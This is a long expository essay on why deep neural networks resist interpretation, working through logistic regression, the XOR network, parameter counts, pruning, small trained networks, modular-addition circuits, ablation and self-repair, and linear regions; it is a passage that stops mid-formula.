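# Why deep networks are hard to interpret: parameter count, non-convex training and non-unique solutions

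## What it would mean to read a trained model

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through several layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers control how strongly the units in one layer affect those in the next. A textbook example may have nine of these numbers, while a large language model has billions. In a working system, a computer program starts with random values and adjusts them gradually until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. The trained network can then sort photographs, estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, or continue a piece of text.

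The people who train a network have all of its parameters and can run it on any input, but they usually can't explain why it gave one answer rather than another, or what a particular parameter does. This is why networks are called "black boxes". Attempts to explain them go back to the late 1980s, as Ras, van Gerven and Haselager note in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018). Researchers call the missing property interpretability, but they have never agreed on a definition, and some of their disagreement about networks comes from wanting to learn different things by reading them. It helps to look first at a model people can read and what they learn from it.

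### Classifiers, losses and training

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns one answer from a fixed set. A bank's classifier might take the number of payments a borrower missed in the past year and their total debt as a percentage of yearly income, and return "default" or "repay". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches, and with two features a person can draw it on paper.

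Designers choose the general form of the function but leave some of its numbers, called parameters or weights, open. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, explain that the architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, defines a class of functions, and a choice of weights picks out one of them. Training searches that class for a good function.

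"Good" needs a measure. A loss is a number that grows as the model's answer on one example gets worse. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the model put a borrower's chance of default at 40%. If the borrower then defaulted, the loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92; if the borrower repaid, it is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. The average loss over the n training examples is the empirical risk:

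R(w) = (L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + Lₙ(w)) / n

Here w stands for all the weights together and Lᵢ(w) for the loss on example i. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the w that makes R(w) as small as possible. Most training programs try to do this by gradient descent, which computes the slope of R with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step downhill, and repeats. Engineers then try the result on a test set of examples kept out of training.

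The formula for R includes only error terms. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) concludes that this kind of training therefore has "no inherent mechanism to prefer robust or interpretable solutions". If the trained weights are readable, that is because of the form of the function or luck.

### A readable case: logistic regression

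In logistic regression the form of the function does make them readable. The model adds up the features, each multiplied by its own coefficient, and treats the total as the log-odds of one answer. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Write m for missed payments and r for debt as a percentage of income. With invented coefficients, the bank's model might be:

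log-odds of default = −4 + 0.8·m + 0.05·r

A borrower with two missed payments and debts of 40% of income has log-odds of default of −4 + 1.6 + 2 = −0.4, or a probability of about 0.40. A third missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, about 2.2, and raises this borrower's probability to 0.60. The change in log-odds is the same for every borrower, but the change in probability depends on where the borrower started. One missed payment has the same effect as 16 percentage points of debt, since 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

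If the bank predicts default whenever the probability exceeds one half, the boundary is the line 0.8·m + 0.05·r = 4, where the log-odds equal zero. It runs from debts of 80% with no missed payments to five missed payments with no debt. The three numbers 0.8, 0.05 and 4 therefore determine the model's prediction for every possible borrower. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the US credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason.

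The training is as easy to follow as the result, because the empirical risk of logistic regression is convex. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define a convex function by the inequality

R((1 − α)·w + α·w′) ≤ (1 − α)·R(w) + α·R(w′)

for any two settings w and w′ and any α between 0 and 1. In words, the error between two settings never rises above the straight line that joins their errors. Now suppose that gradient descent has come to rest at a w where no small step lowers the error, while some distant w′ has a lower error. The straight line from one error to the other slopes downward from the start, and the true error lies on it or beneath it. So settings right next to w must already have a lower error, which contradicts the supposition. Any local minimum of a convex function is therefore a global one.

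According to course notes from Middlebury College, the minimum is unique if the function is strictly convex, meaning that the error at any setting between two others lies below the straight line joining their errors. Logistic regression meets that condition when no feature is redundant, such as debt in cents when debt in dollars is already included. The two classes must also overlap for a minimum to exist. If a line separated defaulters from repayers perfectly, doubling its coefficients would always lower the loss, so no setting would be best. When both conditions hold, two analysts with the same data will reach the same three coefficients wherever they start.

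### The XOR network

A single weighted sum cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), whatever its coefficients. XOR takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in 1969. To see why it holds, suppose that b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 is positive when the answer should be 1, and zero or negative when it should be 0. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then give b ≤ 0 and b + w1 + w2 ≤ 0, which add up to 2b + w1 + w2 ≤ 0. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give b + w1 > 0 and b + w2 > 0, which add up to 2b + w1 + w2 > 0, contradicting the first result.

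A network with one intermediate, or "hidden", layer can do it. Its units, the neurons, each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant (the bias), and pass the total through a non-linear function. The resulting value is the neuron's activation. The non-linear function here is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print a set of weights that works, following an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their two hidden neurons are

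h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The output is f = h1 − 2·h2, and the network's answer is 1 if f exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. All four inputs come out right:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On these inputs, h1 counts how many are on. The second neuron, h2, stays at zero until both are on, and its output weight of −2 then cancels the count. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The straight line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 then separates that point from the other two cases.

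The network has six weights and three biases, two of which are zero. Jurafsky and Martin wrote these nine numbers down by hand, whereas training sets the weights of a practical network.

### What a reader may want

With the loan model, a reader gets several kinds of knowledge from the same three numbers. In other models, a reader can get one kind without the others, and the field still uses Lipton's names for two of them. A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the answer in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of opinion, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that opinions can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. The type of model does little to determine whether it meets this standard. A linear model with enough features would take anyone too long to work through, while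 a compact network like the one for XOR takes half a minute.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The coefficient 0.8 and the two XOR neurons each have one. Because the inputs must also be meaningful, even a linear model is not decomposable if its features are anonymous or heavily processed. Even a clear explanation can be fragile. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

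Lipton's further notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns whether anyone can prove that the learning procedure will reach a unique solution. Some later writers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose "mathematical process from input to output is fully open", which seems to fit any network with published weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the notions as levels, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. That cannot be right under Lipton's definition, because anyone can simulate the XOR network by hand without learning whether a training program would ever find its weights. Stein and Raidl avoid this confusion by using two terms. "Prediction opacity" is ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained function encodes, and "learning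 opacity" is a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training. They stress that more access does not remove learning opacity, since designers can record the whole process and still not understand it.

Someone may also want to know the decision boundary, which simulation does not supply. Given the input (0.3, 0.4), a reader of the XOR network can work out that f = 0.7 and that the answer is 1. Even after a thousand such calculations, the reader would still have to infer the shape of the line, or lines, where the answer changes.

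We can even learn about the function as a whole without understanding its parts. In *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018) trained networks on a survey of how people in Singapore choose to travel. They wanted the quantities that transport economists usually take from coefficients, such as how much money a traveller would give up to save time. They calculated these from the slopes of the network's output, dividing its sensitivity to travel time by its sensitivity to cost, without interpreting any weights. The same calculation on the loan model gives 16 for every borrower. In a network, the ratio can differ between travellers, so a table of results replaces the single coefficient.

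The practical reason for reading a model is often to learn how it will behave on new inputs. Anyone who has the weights can compute the model's answer to a new input, but it is harder to know whether that answer will be sensible in conditions the training data did not cover. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A reader with some medical knowledge could have caught the problem by looking at the coefficient for asthma.

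Lipton's other examples are less encouraging. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Borrowers can game even a fully readable credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio without making them safer to lend to. Someone reading the coefficients could see that this works, but not how many people will try it.

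### The standard argument that deep networks are unreadable

Surveys give much the same reasons why deep networks defeat a reader, often within one paragraph. Taken apart, they come to four premises.

A deep network has too many parameters for anyone to follow. Hsieh, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI*, write that even a simple image classifier may have millions, and that as networks grow, understanding what each parameter contributes "becomes infeasible". They give a figure of 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (2023) argues that people can only understand explanations that use a handful of concepts, so a network with a hundred million parameters is "unfathomable, even though each weight is known".

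**Non-linearity.** In the loan model, a missed payment adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the rest of the borrower's record. Once a signal has gone through several layers of ReLU or similar functions, an input's effect can depend on all the other inputs. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that deep learning's "series of nonlinear operations indeed prevent us from understanding its inner working". They concede in the same sentence that a decision tree is non-linear yet interpretable, so their claim must depend on the operations being applied in series. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, likewise finds that the effect of each predictor is "often lost in this complexity".

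**Non-convex training.** The empirical risk of a deep network is not a convex function of its weights, so training lacks the guarantee that logistic regression has. Fan and colleagues call the landscape "highly non-convex". According to Wang and colleagues, training may end at a local minimum or at a saddle point, a level spot from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Where it ends depends on the starting weights. Lipton complains that the search procedures work well in practice, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

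Many different settings of a network's weights can perform about equally well. Fan and colleagues say that this lack of a unique solution "hurts the model transparency". Wang and colleagues explain that an analyst who retrains a network on the same data with the same design may get a very different model that predicts about as accurately, with no obvious way to choose which one to interpret. In their terms, the model is not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not fix it uniquely. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020) treats a version of this problem as the deeper obstacle to mechanistic explanation, because networks "seem to be vastly underdetermined, yet they still generalize".

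Wang and colleagues derive the non-uniqueness from the non-convexity, but neither property implies the other. A convex function can have many equally good minima, as in logistic regression with a redundant feature, and a non-convex function can have a single global minimum. The premises also affect different kinds of reading. Size mainly makes it hard to simulate the model by hand. Non-linearity means that no single coefficient holds everywhere, so a reader can't take the boundary straight from the weights. Non-convexity is a property of the training problem, so it doesn't matter to someone who is given the nine XOR weights after training. Non-uniqueness casts doubt on whether a given weight has a particular function at all, if another training run could have done without it.

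## The number of parameters and what one of them contributes

The argument from size combines two claims, first that a deep network has too many parameters for anyone to inspect, and second that no parameter has a contribution of its own, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal little even with unlimited time. Surveys usually give figures only for the first. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, blame the difficulty on the complexity of models like ResNet, an image classifier with around 50 million parameters.

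### How long the reading would take

Networks have grown much larger since ResNet. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the company called it the world's largest open-weight system, meaning the largest whose parameters anyone can download. Its successor has the same number of parameters, according to the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

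A person reading one parameter per second without stopping would take 19 months to read ResNet and about 89,000 years to read Kimi K3. Kimi K3 runs only some of its blocks for each fragment of text, so it uses only some of its parameters at a time. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters and 93 layers. Reading the active parameters would still take 3,300 years, and the next fragment may use different ones.

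Such a model is too large for anyone to simulate by hand, but people may still be able to understand it. A twelve-megapixel photograph consists of 36 million numbers, and a viewer can see what it shows at a glance because neighbouring numbers form shapes. Size rules out understanding only if the numbers have no shorter description. Researchers can look for a shorter description by removing parameters to see how many the network needs, or by studying networks that are tiny to begin with.

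### Networks with most of their parameters removed

To prune a network, engineers train it, delete the connections with the smallest weights, retrain the rest and repeat. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy.

Chunyuan Li and colleagues went further in 2018 by restricting the training itself. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had 199,210 parameters, but they let training adjust only 750 numbers, which they collected in a list z. The full set of weights followed from the formula

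w = w₀ + P·z

where w₀ is the random starting point and P is a fixed table of random numbers that converts the 750 into 199,210. The network reached 90% of the accuracy that ordinary training gives.

Many parameters are therefore dispensable, at least for accuracy, though Han's team retrained the network after every round of deletions, which gave the remaining weights a chance to take over from the deleted ones. Neither result makes a network easier to interpret. The pruned AlexNet would still take 78 days to read, and pruning doesn't show what the surviving weights do. The 750 numbers take twelve and a half minutes, but each one shifts all 199,210 weights in a random direction, so it is even less likely than an ordinary weight to provide an explanation.

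### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

If size were the main obstacle, a trained network that fits on one page should be easy to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has published a collection of networks that test this. The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC's researchers have spent most of their time on one family, which finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks take in one number at a time and update the activations of a few neurons at each step:

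new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

Here x is the next number, h is the list of current activations, and A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns h into a score for each position, and the answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest network in the family that ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters. It handles sequences of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. ARC's researchers could write a perfect version by hand, whose neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so that whichever neuron is on identifies the smaller number. The trained network comes close to this. The difference between its two scores is a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. The sign of the difference is always right in four of these regions. In the other two, a and b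 agree to about one part in 2,000, so the network errs only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. From the weights alone, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

ARC counts this as a full understanding, which it defines by counting bits. Each fact about the weights that an explanation relies on, and that could have turned out otherwise, adds some "bits of surprise". Here the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, four comparisons between a and b add 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22, for a total of about 40. An explanation is complete when its total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to find the model. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

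The next model has 32 parameters and handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less" understand it fully, by exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights. A larger model has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. A person could read its weights in seven minutes, but the researchers have not managed to understand it as fully.

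ARC's researchers worked out approximately what five of the network's neurons compute. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more hold the same kind of gap, but each ignores one recent entry when finding the largest number, so comparing either of them with the third neuron shows whether the ignored entry was the largest. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximation grow as the neurons become more complicated. The researchers used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to its parts. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described the models as uninterpreted.

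ARC's standard is far stricter than most readers would need. Even its more modest target, which Hilton recommends as a practical goal, requires deducing the model's performance from its weights at least as accurately as one could estimate it by testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. Someone who only wanted to know roughly what the five neurons do could stop there. But a determined attempt to explain the model completely failed even though it has only a few hundred parameters, so the number of parameters can't be the whole obstacle.

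### Rival explanations of modular addition

Researchers have put even more work into networks that do modular addition, which means returning the remainder when a + b is divided by some number p. With p = 59, a common choice, there are only 3,481 possible inputs, few enough to test every one. These networks have hundreds of neurons, but their structure is very regular, and they are among the best-explained networks. Even so, the explanation of how they work has changed several times.

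Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed the first detailed account in 2023. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, called a frequency. It then adds the two angles by multiplying their coordinates, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb). A candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Others named this the "clock" algorithm.

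A small change to the design seemed to produce a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a version that takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the line gives away the sum. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

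The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes this "pizza" algorithm unreliable when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre whatever their sum. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it answered 32.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

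Both accounts left the hidden layer's computation unexplained. In the pizza network, this layer turns the angle w(a + b)/2 into w(a + b), which Zhong's team had established by running every input and recording the results. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how it does this in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron in effect supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates an integral whose value is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This let them prove limits on the layer's error without running every input, and they confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

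McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) then proposed, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the different algorithms are really one. They compared the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly gives approximate information about the answer, and a handful of frequencies are enough to identify it.

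Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the networks that Zhong's team had labelled clock and pizza. In both kinds, the hidden neurons that shared a frequency arranged the inputs in the same flat disc, which the pizza account predicts and the clock account does not.

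The dispute continued in November 2026, when *Grokking Can Be Steered* reported networks that fall well on the clock side of a test devised by Zhong's team. The test measures how much the correct answer's score varies for reasons other than the difference between a and b. Zhong's team treated values below 0.6 as pizza, and these networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990. The paper also shows that a good fit can easily mislead, since components built for either algorithm explained 81% of artificial data from the other.

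These researchers had the complete weights and every possible input. They agree about the circles and the frequencies but disagree about what happens between the first layer and the last. Having fewer weights would not settle that disagreement, so a better explanation of the difficulty has to come from how the weights combine.

### The output as a sum over paths

In the loan model, the coefficient for missed payments always contributes 0.8·m, whatever the other coefficients are. To see how this fails in a network, it helps to write ReLU as a switch. For any number z, ReLU(z) = g·z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer then computes

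f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · gⱼ(x) · (bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·xᵢ)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to neuron j, bⱼ is the neuron's bias, vⱼ is its output weight and gⱼ(x) is its gate on the input x. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route from an input through a neuron to the output. In a network with more layers, each activation is itself a sum of this kind. Substituting layer by layer gives

f(x) = Σ over all paths of (input at the start) × (product of the weights on the path) × (product of the gates on the path).

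A path from an input to an output passes through one neuron in every hidden layer. Paths also start at the bias of each hidden neuron, with 1 in place of an input. An output bias adds directly to the output.

The number of paths from an input to the output grows much faster than the number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 98,500 weights and 784 million paths. Each weight between the first and second hidden layers lies on 78,400 of those paths.

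Now take one weight w, leading from neuron p to neuron q, and collect all the paths that run through it:

f(x) = w · aₚ(x) · s_q(x) + (all paths that avoid w)

Here aₚ(x) is the activation of neuron p, which depends on the input and on the weights and biases before w. The factor s_q(x) is the sum over all continuations from q to the output, including q's own gate, and it depends on later weights and on which neurons are on. When p is off, w contributes nothing. If s_q has opposite signs for two inputs, the same weight pushes the output in opposite directions. Changing w can also open or close gates, which alters s_q and even the paths that avoid w. For a given input, the output therefore changes by a constant aₚ·s_q per unit change in w only while no gate switches.

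Multiplication alone prevents weights from having separate contributions. In a chain without gates, f = w₂·w₁·x, deleting either weight reduces f to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole output. Doubling one while halving the other leaves f unchanged. But a reader can multiply the two weights and read the result as a single coefficient. Similarly, Yip and colleagues point out that a stack of k linear layers with m neurons each collapses into one table of m² numbers, however deep it is. With ReLU between the layers, all k·m² weights remain, because the gates determine which weights take part in the multiplication, and the gates depend on the input.

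### Deleting weights from the XOR network

The XOR network is small enough to write out every path. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is f = h1 − 2·h2. On the input (1, 1) both neurons are on:

| Path | Contribution at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → output | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 |
| x2 → h1 → output | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 |
| x1 → h2 → output | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 |
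| x2 → h2 → output | 1 · 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| bias of h2 → output | (−1) · (−2) = 2 |
| Sum | f = 0 |

Suppose we delete the weight from x1 to h2. The neuron then receives 1 − 1 = 0, so its activation falls from 1 to 0 and f rises from 0 to 2. Deleting the weight from x2 to h2 instead has the same effect. If we delete both, h2 receives −1, ReLU returns zero, and f is again 2, whereas it would be 4 if each weight were responsible for its own share of the output. If h2 were linear, its value would fall to −1 and f would rise to 4, the sum of the two separate effects.

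The contribution of the weight from x1 to h2 depends on the other weight into h2. On the input (1, 1), deleting the first weight raises f by 2 if the other is in place, but has no effect if the other is already gone. The Shapley value from game theory averages over the two orders of deletion and credits each weight with 1, but other rules for dividing credit give other answers. On (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), neither deletion changes f. The effects of changing the two weights add at (1, 1) only when the changes are small. For example, lowering either weight from 1 to 0.9 raises f by 0.2, and lowering both raises it by 0.4.

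Even so, the network is easy to understand. The neuron h2 detects when both inputs are on, and its function is clear even though that of any one of its weights isn't, because its two input weights and its bias work together. The lack of separate contributions is therefore a reason to look for larger units of explanation, and doesn't prove that none exist.

### Linear models with thousands of features

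Linear models can be enormous too, which is an objection to the argument from size. Fan and colleagues call a linear classifier "totally understandable", but one that sorts 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits needs a weight for every combination of the 784 pixels and ten digits, plus ten biases. That makes 7,850 parameters, more than five times as many as in the largest network in *AlgZoo*. Reading them would take over two hours, and nobody could do the 7,840 multiplications for a single image in their head.

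The objection is right that deep networks are not the only models that are hard to simulate. But in the linear model, unlike the XOR network, each weight adds its value times the brightness of its pixel to the score of its digit, on every image and regardless of the other weights. Deleting a hundred weights therefore changes the score by the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone. Arranging the 784 weights for the digit 3 as a picture also shows where ink raises the score for a 3 and where it lowers it.

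Not every linear coefficient is meaningful, however. In Lipton's example of vaccination and flu risk, the sign of a weight depended on which other features the model included. In images of digits, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the predictions. A pixel's coefficient has a definite effect on the score, but it may be little help in understanding digits.

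So each claim can be true without the other. The digit classifier is too large to simulate, but each of its weights has a fixed effect. The weights in the XOR network have overlapping effects, even though the network takes only half a minute to simulate.

### Ablation and self-repair

Researchers face the deletion problem whenever they try to find out what a part of a large network does. The usual method is ablation, in which they remove or overwrite a neuron or a larger component and measure how the output changes. They can set a neuron's activation to zero or resample it, which means replacing it with its value on another input.

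The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting a group to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This would normally count as good evidence that the group matters for the answer. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The group acted much like a bias that the model needs, and the experiment detected no information in it about particular capitals such as Paris or Stockholm.

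Yavuz also measured all 4,096 subsets of each group, which shows how far the effects add up. They added up almost perfectly for the capital questions, but less well for questions that require two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. In three models, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"), which usually pushed the model from the final answer, Scar, towards the intermediate one, Simba. Subsets of these neurons achieved on average about 80% of the sum of their separate effects, compared with 50% in the XOR example. Such overlap is common enough to matter, but its size varies and has to be measured in each case.

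Ablation has a further complication when later layers depend on the part that the researcher removes. Take a network with one input x and two neurons, the second of which receives both x and the output of the first:

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − u), f = u + v.

For x = 1, the first neuron gives u = 1, which keeps the second at v = 0, and the output is 1. If we ablate u, v rises to 1 and the output is still 1. Ablating u therefore has no effect on the output, although u supplies all of it in the intact network.

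Researchers call this self-repair and detect it by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when they remove the part but hold all later parts at their original activations. The total effect is the change in the output when the later parts can respond to the removal. In the example, u has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.

Trained language models show the same pattern. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified three attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Disabling all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before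 began copying the name instead.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the effect for whole attention layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Later layers compensated even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

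The compensation is usually incomplete. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed single attention heads from several models and tested the models on ordinary text instead of specially chosen sentences. Later parts of the models generally restored only some of the head's direct effect, though occasionally they restored more than was lost, and the amount varied greatly between texts. Some of the restoration came from a normalisation step near the end of these models, which divides all activations by their overall size. Removing a head can reduce that size, so the division leaves everything else larger. This alone could restore up to 30% of the direct effect.

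A small change after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part contributed nothing. To find out what the part was doing in the intact network, a researcher also needs to measure its direct effect. That measurement also depends on whether they replaced the part's activation with zero or with a typical value.

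## The shape of a deep network's decision boundary

If single weights have no contribution of their own, a reader can instead study a classifier's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. In the loan model, the boundary is a straight line, and the three numbers that define it come directly from the model's coefficients. A ReLU network's boundary also consists of flat pieces, and the weights determine every piece exactly. But finding the pieces takes further calculation, and there may be far too many to find.

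### Linear regions

Take an input, run the network and note which neurons are on. As long as none of them switches, every gate is a constant 0 or 1, so each layer only multiplies and adds. A network with two hidden layers then computes

f(x) = W₃·G₂·(W₂·G₁·(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's are tables of weights and the b's are lists of biases. G₁ and G₂ keep the values of the active neurons and replace the others with zero. Multiplying everything out leaves f(x) = a·x + c, a linear formula with one coefficient per input, like the loan model's.

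The inputs that share this pattern of active neurons form a linear region. The region ends where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. A different formula applies across that edge, but the two formulas agree on the edge because the neuron contributes zero there whether we count it as on or off. The function is therefore continuous, but its slope changes at the edges.

Each region's piece of the decision boundary is the set of points in that region where a·x + c = threshold. Together, these pieces form the whole boundary. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) states this as a theorem for any classifier built from piecewise linear functions.

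In the XOR network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), f = h1 − 2·h2 and the threshold is 0.5:

| Region | h1 | h2 | Formula | Where f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | off | off | f = 0 | nowhere |
| 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | on | off | f = x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 = 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | on | on | f = 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 1.5 |

Two neurons could have four on/off patterns, but h2 is never on while h1 is off, so there are three regions. The boundary consists of two parallel lines, and the network outputs 1 in the strip between them. The neurons switch along other lines, where x1 + x2 equals 0 or 1. The value 1.5 in the boundary is not among the nine parameters. It comes from solving an equation that involves both neurons and the threshold, so even this boundary takes some algebra to find.

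### Folding and the largest possible number of regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along one straight line, or along a flat surface if there are more than two inputs. With n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. In deeper layers the lines are no longer straight. A second-layer neuron receives the activations of the first layer, so the line along which it switches changes direction wherever it crosses a first-layer line. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, describe this as folding, and they note that the formulas for the angles become unwieldy beyond two layers.

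Folding also lets a network repeat itself. The output of the XOR network rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x1 + x2 goes from 0 to 2, so it takes every value in between twice. Suppose we add a second pair of neurons that read f instead of the inputs:

g = ReLU(2f) − 2·ReLU(2f − 1)

As f rises to 1, g rises and then falls, and it does so again as f falls. If the answer is now 1 when g exceeds 0.5, the boundary has four parallel lines, where x1 + x2 equals 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. A third pair of neurons would make eight lines, and ten pairs would make 1,024. A network with all 20 neurons in one hidden layer can change its answer at most 21 times along any straight line.

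Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to show how many regions a deep network can have. For d inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L neurons, each layer having at least d, the maximum is at least

⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d × (C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d))

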